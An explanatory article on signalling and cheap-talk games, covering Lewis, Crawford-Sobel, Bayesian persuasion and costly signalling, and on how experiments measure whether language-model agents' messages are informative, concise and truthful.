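# Signalling games between language-model agents and whether their messages are informative

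## What is a signalling game, and how are language-model agents fitted into one?

A signalling game is a model of communication from game theory. One player, the sender, knows something that the other, the receiver, does not, and chooses a message. The receiver sees only the message and then acts. Each player's gain depends on what the sender knew and what the receiver did. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meaning by convention. Economists developed related games from the 1970s onwards to study, for instance, what an employer can learn about an applicant from a college degree.

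Researchers now use large language models as the sender, the receiver or both. In this literature, a language-model agent is a model that receives a role, some information and an instruction, and whose text counts as a move. These games have practical interest because a model that summarises a CV or drafts a negotiating message may have read things its user has not, and the user acts on what it writes. A signalling game reduces this situation to a few parts that an experimenter can control and count. The experimenter can then ask whether the messages are informative, meaning that a receiver who knows how the sender talks can predict the hidden fact better after reading them. Other questions are whether the messages are short and whether they are truthful, meaning that their ordinary sense matches what the sender knows. Even a very small game can show that a message can be informative without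 being truthful.

### The parts of the game

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) writes the game as a list, $\langle S, M, A, P, \sigma, \rho, u\rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, where a state is the fact that the sender knows and the receiver does not (economists also call it the sender's type). $P$ is the prior, the probability of each state before the sender sends a message. $M$ is the set of messages, and $A$ is the set of actions open to the receiver. The sender's strategy $\sigma$ gives the probability of each message in each state, and the receiver's strategy $\rho$ gives the probability of each action after each message. The payoff function $u$ assigns a number to every combination of state and action. Freeborn needs only one payoff function because his players want the same thing. When players' interests differ, the sender and receiver have separate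 payoff functions, $u_S$ and $u_R$.

The message does not appear in $u$, so the choice of message does not directly affect payoffs. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use "signalling game" only when the signal itself affects payoffs, as going to college does, and "cheap talk" when it does not. Writers on language models call both "signalling games".

### Two states, two messages, two actions

In Lewis's simplest case, the states $s_0$ and $s_1$ each have probability 1/2. Action $a_0$ is right in $s_0$, and $a_1$ is right in $s_1$. Both players get 1 if the receiver takes the right action and 0 otherwise, so neither has any reason to mislead the other. Their only difficulty is that the messages $m_0$ and $m_1$ have no built-in link to either state.

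Without randomising, the sender has four strategies: send $m_0$ in $s_0$ and $m_1$ in $s_1$, do the reverse, always send $m_0$, or always send $m_1$. The receiver also has four, which makes sixteen pairs. In two of them, the sender uses a different message in each state and the receiver decodes it correctly, so both get 1 in every round. Lewis called these pairs signalling systems, and economists call them separating equilibria, since neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In two other pairs, the sender also separates the states but the receiver takes each message to mean the other state, so both get 0. In the remaining twelve, both get 0.5 on average because the receiver's action has no connection with the state.

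Four of those twelve are also equilibria. If the receiver always takes $a_0$, the sender gains nothing by changing its messages, and if the sender always sends $m_0$, the receiver can do no better than guess. Sending one message in several states is called pooling. Play in which the messages do not depend on the state and the receiver ignores them is called babbling, even if the sender tosses a coin to choose between $m_0$ and $m_1$. With three or more states, the sender can also partly pool, so that some states share a message and others have their own.

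The information that a message $m$ carries about a state $s$, in bits, is $\log_2\,[P(s\mid m)/P(s)]$, the logarithm of the factor by which the message raises the state's probability. In a signalling system, the message raises the true state's probability from 1/2 to 1, so it carries $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Under pooling, the probability stays at 1/2 and the message carries no information. In the strategy pairs with a payoff of 0, the sender separates the states, so the message still carries 1 bit, yet the players do worse than if they had never communicated. Given the prior, the information in a message depends only on the sender's strategy, whereas the payoff also depends on how the receiver acts on the message. A low score in an experiment therefore does not show that the messages were uninformative.

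*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2018) studies how players without a shared code might learn one. Its learners are simple, and repeat each choice with a probability proportional to the reward that choice has earned so far. Argiento and co-workers had already proved that two such learners eventually reach a signalling system in the game just described. Hu and colleagues prove that with more states, the learners have a positive probability of settling on a code in which several states share one signal or one state has several signals. They give an example that reaches only 80% of the best possible efficiency. So common interest and unlimited practice do not guarantee a fully informative code.

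### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The receiver's best action depends on what it believes after the message, and an account of equilibrium therefore has to cover beliefs as well as strategies. The usual concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Tirole (1991) treated in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*. It has two conditions, as set out in Ohio State University's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*. Each player's strategy must be optimal given that player's beliefs and the other's strategy, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. For players who do not randomise, with $m^*(s)$ for the message sent in state $s$ and $a^*(m)$ for the action taken after message $m$, this comes to

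$$\mu(s\mid m)=\frac{P(s)\,\sigma(m\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\sigma(m\mid s')},\quad a^*(m)\in\arg\max_a\sum_s\mu(s\mid m)\,u_R(s,a),\quad m^*(s)\in\arg\max_m u_S\big(s,a^*(m)\big).$$

Here $\mu(s\mid m)$ is the receiver's belief in state $s$ after message $m$. In the separating equilibrium of the Lewis game, the formula gives $\mu(s_0\mid m_0)=1$, so $a_0$ is the best reply. If the sender pools on $m_0$, the formula gives $\mu(s_0\mid m_0)=1/2$.

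If the sender never sends a particular message, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero, so the rule can't determine what the receiver should believe on seeing it. The theory then allows the receiver any belief, and some equilibria survive only because of what the receiver would have concluded from a message that is never sent. This is a technicality when there are only two messages, but nearly every possible English sentence is one that the sender never sends. When the receiver is a language model, an experimenter can give it such a sentence and observe its response, which the theory does not predict.

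### Language models in the roles

In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) survey work on interacting language models under four headings: players, strategies, payoffs and information. They note that an agent's possible moves are all the texts it could write. Researchers must choose how to define each of these parts when they model language-model agents as players in a game.

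The state can be anything that the sender's prompt contains and the receiver's lacks, such as a single number or a private document like the database record behind a recommendation. *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) adapts Lewis's game to image descriptions, and the state is a picture that the listener has to pick out from among distractors. *LinguaGame* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents act as judges and lawyers in simulated court hearings. It treats the speaker's aim for the next utterance, and the way the speaker pursues it, as the hidden state. For instance, a speaker might check the evidence by challenging its legality. An utterance is informative in this game if the listener can tell what the speaker is trying to do and how, even if it doesn't help settle the facts of the case, such as whether disputed receipts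 are genuine.

The prior is usually a random draw that the experimenter controls, but a pretrained model also brings its own expectations, which may not match the draw. The message is free text in principle, though many designs restrict it. Ye and colleagues generate three candidate utterances at each turn and choose among them, and the image game caps the number of words. The action may be a guess, a choice from a list or a number. The receiver need not be a language model. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a statistical procedure that learns from the sender's own messages how their wording relates to the state. This makes the receiver calibrated, whereas a credulous receiver takes messages at face value.

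The payoff is the hardest part of a signalling game to reproduce with language-model agents. A researcher can write it into the prompt, leave it to an algorithm outside the model, or use it as a reward in training, and this choice largely determines the game's purpose.

### Three uses of the game

Researchers can use a signalling game to test a model's behaviour. Hasani Balyani and colleagues give a model a number between 0 and 1 and tell it that it does best if the receiver's estimate is a fixed distance (the bias) above that number. This payoff exists only as a statement in the prompt. The researchers then compare the model's messages with those that equilibrium theory allows.

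A language model is only told about payoffs in its prompt and doesn't actually receive them. Its habits of answering come from earlier training, much of which may have rewarded helpful and accurate replies. In this benchmark, the sender's messages revealed almost the same amount whether the prompt told it to maximise its own payoff or stressed honesty. Inability does not fully explain this, since some of the models came much closer to equilibrium messages once a hint told them how many categories to use.

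Studies of other games have found similar results. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game without hidden information in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The study multiplied all the penalties by a common factor, which should not change the strategy of a player who cares only about the expected total. Yet the models cooperated more under ordinary and high penalties than under very low ones. Switching the prompt from English to Vietnamese often reversed their behaviour.

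A language model may depart from equilibrium because its preferences differ from the stated payoff, or because it pursues that payoff badly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, published in 2026, estimates both factors together from play in three social dilemmas, allowing for concern about inequality and the environment as well as material gain. Unless the two explanations are separated, a departure from equilibrium is evidence of how the model behaves under a prompt, but only weak evidence of its aims.

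*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a signalling game to choose the answer to a question when a model's different ways of scoring the candidates disagree. A coin toss sets the state to "correct" or "incorrect". A generator sees the state and picks one of the candidate answers, and a discriminator guesses the state from that answer alone. Both score 1 if the guess is right. The generator and the discriminator are the same language model under two kinds of prompt, and a separate algorithm computes the payoffs and adjusts the probabilities of the answers. The model is never shown the payoffs, so the method does not depend on the model trying to maximize them.

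A signalling game can serve as a training environment for language models. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, uses the game Among Us, in which a crew has to find a hidden imposter. The training method rewards a speaker according to how its message changes the other crewmates' beliefs about who the imposter is. Training changes the model itself, making rewarded messages more likely. The reward therefore influences behaviour more strongly than a payoff described in a prompt, but only the behaviour it measures.

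### What changes from Lewis's setting

Lewis's signals start out without meaning. The same is true in much of the older machine-learning work, in which, as *GlossoGen* (2026) recounts, researchers trained pairs of neural networks from scratch to invent a code. Language models, by contrast, already have a language. Even when an experiment restricts them to arbitrary signals, as *From Signals to Structure* (2026) does, they have a structured set of concepts that the signals can be attached to. What they learn between rounds also depends on the record of past play that each agent keeps, whereas Lewis-style learners adjust their probabilities directly.

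Messages with ready-made meanings solve most of the coordination problem, but they can also be false in a sense that the bare game doesn't allow. Suppose the question in the consensus game is where Barack Obama was born, and the candidate answers are Honolulu and Nairobi. With two states, two messages and two actions, this is the Lewis game again, with the same two signalling systems. In one, the generator sends "Honolulu" for "correct" and "Nairobi" for "incorrect". In the other, it does the opposite and the discriminator decodes accordingly. Both systems have a payoff of 1 and carry a full bit of information, but the second treats a false answer as correct. Because the payoffs don't favour the true answer, Jacob and colleagues deduct a penalty that grows as either player strays from the language model's original probabilities. The penalty brings in the ordinary meaning of "Honolulu" from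 the model's pretraining, so it works only as well as those original probabilities are accurate.

The other change is that sender and receiver may be copies of one model. The same version of GPT plays both parts in *From Signals to Structure*, and Ye and colleagues run all their courtroom roles on a single base model. Lewis's players face two equally good codes and have to settle on the same one. Two copies with the same training are likely to favour the same code from the start, which makes coordination easier. The result is harder to interpret, because a copy may understand a message through a shared habit that a person or a different model does not have. Copies can also agree because they share a mistake. To find out whether the message would inform anyone else, a researcher has to test it on a different receiver.

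## When does theory predict informative messages?

In the Lewis game, babbling is an equilibrium alongside the signalling systems, even though both players want the same thing. As Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games*, babbling is an equilibrium in every game of cheap talk, where messages have no direct effect on payoffs, bind no one and cannot be checked. Equilibrium theory therefore never guarantees that cheap talk will be informative, but it can set an upper limit on how informative the messages could be, given what the two players want.

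Free messages can carry information only if senders in different states want different actions from the receiver. A job applicant who wants the highest possible wage whatever her ability doesn't meet this condition. If some sentence led employers to offer more, every applicant would use it, and employers would learn nothing from it. Many advisers do want different actions in different states. An agency may know what a public project ought to cost and want a somewhat larger budget than the legislature does, but not an unlimited one. It wants a smaller budget for a small project than for a large one, which leaves room for some communication.

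### A sender with a bias

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much room there is. The simplest version of their model draws the state $s$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The sender sees $s$ and sends a free message, and the receiver then chooses a number $a$. The payoffs are

$$u_R=-(a-s)^2,\qquad u_S=-(a-s-b)^2.$$

The receiver does best when $a=s$, and the sender does best when $a=s+b$, where $b>0$ is the sender's bias. With a squared loss, the receiver's best action after any message is the average of $s$ given that message.

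No equilibrium reveals the state exactly if $b>0$. Suppose $b=0.12$ and the state is 0.50. If the receiver took reports at face value, the sender would report 0.62. If the receiver expected this and subtracted 0.12, the sender would report 0.74. The sender gains by exaggerating a little more than any fixed amount the receiver subtracts.

Vagueness can survive where precision cannot. Suppose the sender divides the range into $N$ intervals with boundaries $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_N=1$ and discloses only which interval contains the state. After the message for interval $i$, the receiver chooses the midpoint, $a_i=(t_{i-1}+t_i)/2$. A sender whose state lies exactly on the boundary $t_i$ must be indifferent between the actions on either side, $a_i$ and $a_{i+1}$, since otherwise some senders near the boundary would gain by sending the neighbouring message. The boundary sender's ideal action, $t_i+b$,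 therefore lies halfway between the two:

$$t_i+b=\frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}=\frac{t_{i-1}+2t_i+t_{i+1}}{4}.$$

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

$$t_{i+1}-t_i=(t_i-t_{i-1})+4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length $\ell_1$, the lengths add up to $N\ell_1+2bN(N-1)$, and this sum has to equal 1. Since $\ell_1$ must be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if $2bN(N-1)<1$. The largest such number is

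$$N^*(b)=\left\lceil-\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+\tfrac2b}\,\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.04 allows four and 0.08 allows three. From $b=1/4$ upwards, only babbling is left. Hasani Balyani and colleagues took these numbers as the standard for their test of language models.

The intervals get longer as the state rises. With $b=0.04$ and four intervals, the lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, so the messages are more precise about low states than about high ones. A sender who wants the receiver to choose a high action has little to gain from pretending that the state is very low, so the receiver can believe even a precise claim that it is.

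At $b=0.12$, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals. The lower one has length $(1-0.48)/2=0.26$ and the upper one has length 0.74, so the boundary is at 0.26. The sender's message is "low" for states below the boundary and "high" for states above it. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.13 and to "high" with 0.63. At the boundary, the sender's ideal action is 0.38, which is 0.25 from each response, so it is indifferent, as equilibrium requires. In state 0.30, the sender's ideal action is 0.42. It sends "high" because the resulting action is 0.21 above its ideal, while "low" would produce an action 0.29 below it.

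The receiver's average squared error within an interval of length $\ell$ is $\ell^2/12$, and the state falls in that interval with probability $\ell$, so the expected loss is $(0.26^3+0.74^3)/12\approx0.0352$. Under babbling, the receiver always chooses 0.5 and has an expected loss of $1/12\approx0.0833$. The two-word code removes more than half of that loss and carries about 0.83 bits.

In any equilibrium of this game, the receiver's errors average zero, so the sender's expected loss is the receiver's expected loss plus $b^2$. For $b=0.12$, the sender's expected loss is 0.0496 with two intervals and 0.0977 under babbling. If the sender could reveal every state exactly and be believed, its loss would be only $b^2=0.0144$. Before learning the state, the sender would therefore prefer to report it honestly. Once it knows the state, it has an incentive to exaggerate, which leaves both players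 worse off.

Crawford and Sobel's results extend beyond squared losses and uniform states. Under fairly general conditions, every equilibrium in effect divides the range of states into intervals, and there is at least one equilibrium for each number of intervals from one up to the maximum. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds. With some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel also show that both players expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the receiver does better in it as the two players' preferences become more similar.

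This ranking holds for both players on average, before the sender learns the state. After learning it, some senders would prefer babbling. With $b=0.12$ and a state of 0.38, for example, the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.50. The receiver does so under babbling but chooses 0.63 in the informative equilibrium.

The ceiling also depends on having one adviser and one number to report. Sobel describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which the sender knows several quantities and the receiver takes an action on each. A sender biased upwards on all of them may be unable to report credibly how large any one is, but can credibly say which is larger. For example, claiming that one project deserves more money than another raises one budget at the expense of the other, so a general wish for bigger budgets gives the sender no reason to misreport the ranking. With two informed advisers who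 report separately, the receiver can compare their reports, and full revelation becomes possible if their biases are small enough.

### A sender who can commit

The biased adviser would gain from being able to commit to honesty. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender that can commit in advance to a rule for how its messages will depend on the state. The receiver sees the rule, and the sender cannot alter or suppress the resulting message.

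Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has a prosecutor and a judge, who both know that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. (They assume that she convicts when indifferent.) The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction. He chooses an investigation, meaning the witnesses to call and the forensic tests to run, and he must by law report its full outcome.

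With an uninformative investigation, the judge always acquits. With one that settles the question, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also returns "guilty" for some fraction $x$ of the innocent. After that result, the probability of guilt is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7x}.$$

This is at least 1/2 if $x\le 3/7$. The prosecutor picks $x=3/7$, and the result is "guilty" with probability $0.3+0.7\times3/7=0.6$. The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. She isn't making a mistake, because Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the prior, and they do: $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.3$.

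The messages are informative, but they don't make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Her initial uncertainty is about 0.88 bits. After "innocent" she has none left, and after "guilty" she faces even odds, which is 1 bit, so on average 0.60 bits remain and the investigation has conveyed about 0.28 bits. If she acquitted everyone without any investigation, she would be right about the 70% who are innocent. Under the prosecutor's scheme she correctly convicts the guilty 30%, correctly acquits 40%, and wrongly convicts the remaining 30%. She is still right 70% of the time, while the conviction rate rises from zero to 60%.

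The information is worthless to the judge because it never makes her strictly prefer to convict. "Guilty" raises the probability of guilt only to the point where either verdict has the same expected payoff. A judge who needed only a 40% probability of guilt to convict would benefit from the same messages. A message's usefulness to a receiver therefore differs from how much it informs her, because its usefulness depends on the decision she faces.

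The scheme fails without commitment. A prosecutor who could misreport the result would always say "guilty", because he wants a conviction in every state, so his message would be as uninformative as the job applicant's. Commitment also rules out babbling caused by a failure of coordination, because the announced scheme fixes what each message means. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender who can commit gains at least as much from communicating as it could in any other communication game with the same preferences. Their model therefore gives an upper bound on what senders can gain from communicating, even in settings where nobody can commit.

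Whether commitment helps the receiver depends on the game. The biased adviser of the previous model would use it to reveal everything, cutting its own loss from 0.0496 to 0.0144 and the receiver's from 0.0352 to zero. The prosecutor uses it to reveal just enough to win a conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow explain the difference by how the sender's payoff varies with the receiver's belief. If the payoff is a convex function of that belief, spreading the receiver's beliefs out raises the sender's average payoff, so full disclosure is best for the sender. If it is concave, revealing nothing is best. The prosecutor's payoff is neither convex nor concave, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2, so he discloses in part. They also find that bringing the two players' preferences closer can reduce how much the sender discloses, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model closer preferences allow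 more disclosure.

Commitment this strong is less common than talk, but it exists. In the United States, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. A school also commits itself when it adopts a coarse grading policy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the better model for language-model advisers, which write their messages after reading the relevant facts and aren't bound by an externally verified policy.

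### Costs, evidence and reputation

Three other things can make a message believable: it may be harder to send when it is false, the receiver may be able to check it, or the sender may want to be believed in later exchanges.

In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, a signal can be informative because sending it takes less effort for those with more of the hidden quality, which economists call the single-crossing condition. Suppose half of all workers produce 10 and half produce 0, and employers pay what they expect a worker to produce. A year of education adds nothing to output, and its effort is equivalent to losing 1 in pay for a productive worker and 2 for an unproductive one. If employers pay 10 to anyone with at least five years of education and 0 to everyone else, a productive worker studies for five years and nets 5. An unproductive worker who did the same would net 0, no better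 than leaving school at once, so education reveals productivity completely.

Conveying this information wastes resources, however. If nobody studied, employers would pay everyone 5. The productive worker would still net 5, the unproductive worker would get 5 instead of nothing, and employers would break even, as they do when workers study. Sobel notes that in standard models of this kind, every sender except the one of lowest quality must waste resources to distinguish itself.

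Costly signalling also has uninformative equilibria. Workers may all skip extra education because employers would infer nothing favourable from it. Economists have tried to exclude such outcomes by restricting what a receiver may infer from a signal that nobody normally sends. Under Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, the receiver must not attribute such a signal to a sender who couldn't possibly gain by sending it. An unproductive worker who gave up a wage of 5 to study for four years would net 2 at best, so an employer should conclude that anyone with four years of education is productive and pay them 10. A productive worker would then net 6 by studying and has a reason to do so, which rules out the uninformative equilibrium. But the criterion gives an odd result when unproductive workers are very rare. If they are 1% of the total, employers could pay everyone 9.9 without any schooling,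 yet the criterion still selects the equilibrium in which productive workers spend 5 on education to earn 10.

When receivers can check a sender's evidence, messages can be fully informative without this waste. In Grossman's and Milgrom's 1981 models, a sender may withhold information but cannot lie. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove her skill by playing, though she can't prove that she is no better than she sounds. Suppose five pianists have skills from 1 to 5, and a concert hall pays each what it expects her skill to be. If none of them plays, the hall pays 3, so the pianists with skills 4 and 5 prefer to play. The hall then pays silent pianists only 2, because their skills must be 1, 2 or 3. The pianist with skill 3 now plays too, which lowers the pay for the remaining two to 1.5, so the pianist with skill 2 also plays. Only the pianist with skill 1 stays silent, and the hall can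 infer her skill from her silence.

The argument holds only if the hall knows that each pianist could have played. If some good pianists had no piano, silence would be ambiguous, and weak pianists could stay silent without revealing that they were weak. The two sides must also agree on which states are better, and Sobel points to more general settings in which checkable information stays hidden. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies a case between evidence that rules out lies and talk in which lying carries no penalty. The sender can falsify a message, but doing so lowers the sender's payoff.

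When players meet repeatedly, reputation can make messages informative even without costly signals or evidence. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend, who shares its interests, or an enemy, who has opposed ones. An enemy may tell the truth for a while to gain the receiver's trust, then lie when a decision is important enough to justify losing it. Early messages from either kind of sender can therefore be truthful and useful, but a good record is least reliable when the stakes suddenly rise. A sender may also care about looking well informed rather than friendly, which gives it a reason to report what the receiver already expects and makes its messages less informative.

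### Which words?

An equilibrium of a cheap-talk game determines how much the sender reveals, but not the wording. Swapping "low" and "high" in the two-interval equilibrium with $b=0.12$ changes neither the payoffs nor the 0.83 bits but makes every message false, much like the reversed code for Honolulu and Nairobi in the consensus game. *Meaningful Talk* (Streb and Torrens, 2015) gives the example of a used-car seller who prints a phone number in a newspaper advertisement. Any fixed way of scrambling the digits gives another equilibrium if buyers know how to unscramble them, but ordinary readers would not know how. The theory also leaves the length of the message open, so the sender could express "low" in one word or in fifty pages.

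Sobel explains that the usual restrictions on how receivers interpret unsent messages have no effect in cheap talk, because any unused message can be made a synonym for one already in use, so that every message is sent.

Joseph Farrell's 1993 proposal starts from the fact that people can understand a sentence even if they have never heard it in a given game. He called such a message a neologism. Suppose a sender announces that its state belongs to some set $G$, and that exactly the senders whose states are in $G$ would be better off than in the current equilibrium if the receiver believed the announcement. Farrell argued that the announcement is then credible, and that an equilibrium it would upset should not count as stable.

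This test rejects too many equilibria. Suppose the sender in the most informative equilibrium, where the receiver's actions are 0.13 and 0.63, announces that its state is above 0.593. A receiver who believed it would choose about 0.797. All senders above 0.593 prefer this to 0.63, and all senders below 0.593 are better off with their existing messages. The announcement is therefore credible by Farrell's standard, so the equilibrium fails the test. Babbling also fails, which leaves no equilibrium that passes. Sobel reports the same outcome for the leading examples of cheap talk and finds Matthew Rabin's criticism of the test on this ground convincing.

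A milder condition requires only that the sender with the lowest state does not wish the receiver knew it. With $b=0.12$ and a state of 0, the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.12. The receiver would choose 0 if it knew the state, but chooses 0.13 in the two-interval equilibrium, which is closer to what the sender wants. Under babbling it chooses 0.5, so the sender would prefer the receiver to know the state. The condition thus eliminates babbling and keeps the informative equilibrium. Chen, Kartik and Sobel proved that, under the assumptions that make the equilibria easy to rank, only the one with the most intervals satisfies it. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) takes another approach to selection, adding a second channel with a penalty for misreporting and letting that penalty shrink towards zero. Neither the condition on the lowest state nor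 the ranking of equilibria rules out a sender that has swapped "low" and "high".

Streb and Torrens show that a small penalty for lying rules out babbling but does not settle which word means what. In their example, two people want to meet, one of them is at a place on the left or on the right, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. The sender loses a small amount $\varepsilon$ if it misstates its location. Babbling is then no longer an equilibrium, because a sender whom nobody heeds does better to tell the truth and avoid the penalty, which gives the receiver a reason to listen. However, the reversed code, in which "right" means left and "left" means right, is still an equilibrium. A sender on the left who says "right" gets $1-\varepsilon$. If it told the truth, the receiver would go the wrong way and the sender would get 0.

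Demichelis and Weibull (2008) give honesty even less weight. Their players prefer it only when their material payoffs are equal. This preference would also make an ignored sender truthful in the meeting game, but a sender using a reversed code that works would have no reason to abandon it, because telling the truth would make the players fail to meet.

Similarly, a penalty on length does not guarantee brief messages. If two messages lead to the same action, the sender will use the shorter one, but long messages can persist if the receiver would misread any short one. In the two-interval game, if the receiver took every brief message to mean that the state is 0, every sender would accept a small penalty to send the long message that leads to action 0.13 or 0.63. Penalties on lying and length favour truthful, brief codes, but a worse code can persist if the receiver expects something else.

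Streb and Torrens therefore put the restriction on the receiver. They give up perfect Bayesian equilibrium and let the receiver either trust the literal content of a message in a shared language or disregard it. Scrambled phone numbers and reversed directions can then no longer inform anyone, and any message that does inform has its ordinary meaning. Babbling remains possible because the receiver may still disregard the message. They add a rule that excludes babbling when senders in every state would want to reveal what they know, as the two people trying to meet do.

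## How can informative, concise, truthful and persuasive messages be told apart?

Equilibrium theory limits how much information a sender can reveal but does not determine the wording, so an experimenter has to measure information and truth separately. Length and persuasive effect also need their own measures, because a sender can do well on any one of the four and badly on the others.

### Four sellers and two buyers

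Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. The seller knows which it is and describes the product to a buyer, who scores 1 for a right decision (buying a good product or declining a bad one) and 0 for a wrong one. Without a message, the buyer is right half the time.

An honest seller calls good products "good" and bad products "bad". A second seller says "good" whatever the product is like. A third calls bad products "good" and good products "bad". A fourth seller is honest but uses forty words to say whether a product is good or bad.

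Each seller may face a calibrated buyer, who knows from past sales how the seller uses words, or a credulous one.

| Seller | Information | True messages | Words per message | Calibrated buyer is right | Credulous buyer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 bit | 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Always says "good" | 0 bits | 50% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Inverts the words | 1 bit | 0% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
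| Honest but long-winded | 1 bit | 100% | 40 | 100% | 100% |

The honest seller and the inverter convey the same information in the same number of words, and a calibrated buyer does equally well with either. They differ only in whether their messages are true and in how well the credulous buyer does.

A seller who always says "good" sells to a credulous buyer every time. An honest seller and an inverter, who calls good products bad and bad products good, each sell half the time, so sales figures cannot distinguish them, even though every product the inverter sells is bad. A record of true statements is not enough to show that messages are informative either, because a seller who only says, correctly, that the box is blue conveys no information.

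### Information

Mutual information averages the information in a message, as measured in the Lewis game, over all states and messages:

$$I(S;M)=\sum_{s}\sum_{m}P(s)\,\sigma(m\mid s)\,\log_2\frac{\sigma(m\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\sigma(m\mid s')}.$$

Messages can also convey amounts of information between the 0 and 1 bit shown in the table. For example, a seller who calls all of the good products and half of the bad ones "good" conveys about 0.31 bits.

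Dividing by the entropy of the state gives a normalised value between 0 and 1:

$$I_{\text{norm}}=\frac{I(S;M)}{H(S)},\qquad H(S)=-\sum_s P(s)\log_2P(s).$$

A state that can take any value between 0 and 1 has no finite entropy in this sense, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues sort the states into 20 bins of equal width, which makes the maximum $\log_2 20\approx4.32$ bits. The choice of bins slightly affects the result. The two-interval equilibrium for a bias of 0.12 carries 0.83 bits, but only 0.79 after binning, because its boundary at 0.26 falls inside a bin. Dividing 0.79 by the maximum gives a normalised value of 0.18. Comparisons between studies require the same bins.

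If the seller has only two words, an experimenter can estimate these probabilities by counting. Counting fails with free text because a language model may never write the same sentence twice. If every message in the record is unique, each one appears with only one state, so a simple count gives an estimate of one full bit even when the seller is babbling.

The usual remedy is a decoder, a model or statistical procedure that reads a message $m$ and assigns a probability $R(s\mid m)$ to each state. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, a theoretical work on how shared languages arise, note that the average log-probability a receiver gives to the true state is, up to a constant, a lower bound on mutual information. The constant is the entropy of the state:

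$$I(S;M)\;\ge\;H(S)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2R(s\mid m)\big].$$

If a decoder always gives the true state a probability of 0.9, the seller's messages carry at least $1+\log_2 0.9\approx0.85$ bits. If a credulous decoder instead gives a probability of 0.9 to the literal sense of the inverter's messages, the bound is $1+\log_2 0.1\approx-2.32$ bits, although the messages carry 1 bit. A low estimate may therefore be due to a poor decoder, as happened in the cheap-talk benchmark when the first decoder misread messages that stated intervals.

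A decoder that memorises the messages it learned from can also give too high an estimate. To prevent this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues divide the messages into five parts and decode each part with a procedure fitted to the other four.

### Usefulness, length and truth

The usefulness of messages to a receiver is the payoff it gets with them, minus the best it could expect without them:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[u_R(s,a(m))\big]-\max_a\mathbb{E}\big[u_R(s,a)\big].$$

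Here $a(m)$ is the action the receiver actually takes. The honest seller raises either buyer's payoff by 0.5, while the inverter raises the calibrated buyer's payoff by 0.5 and lowers the credulous buyer's by the same amount. Messages can also be informative but have zero usefulness, as when the judge received 0.28 bits from the prosecutor and gained nothing from them.

A simple measure of concision is information per token. A token is the unit of text that language models read and write, often a word or part of one. If we count each word as one token, the honest seller conveys 1 bit per token and the long-winded seller conveys 0.025 bits.

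The ratio of information to words can reward a sender for leaving things out. With four equally likely states, a one-word message that narrows them to two conveys 1 bit per word. A three-word message that identifies the state conveys 2 bits, or only 0.67 per word, even though it lets the receiver name the state correctly every time instead of half the time. It is safer to compare the number of tokens each sender needs to bring the same receiver to the same accuracy.

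Taniguchi and colleagues discuss a training objective with a different penalty, a message's surprisal, $-\log p(m)$, which psycholinguists use to represent a reader's processing effort. Forty words of stock phrases may have lower surprisal than ten unexpected words, so surprisal doesn't replace a count of tokens.

Truthfulness is measured by the share of messages that are true as far as the sender knows, so a seller who unknowingly passes on a mistaken inspection report is truthful even though the message is false. In an experiment, the prompt usually determines what the sender knows.

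A message's literal meaning can be unclear. In the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, models often sent the state plus their bias as a bare number, like the biased adviser who reports 0.62 when the state is 0.50. These messages are fully informative to a calibrated receiver, who can subtract the bias. The message "0.62" is false if it reports the state but true if it gives the action the sender wants. An experimenter has to decide how to read such a message before scoring it, preferably by asking the sender a question that allows only one reading.

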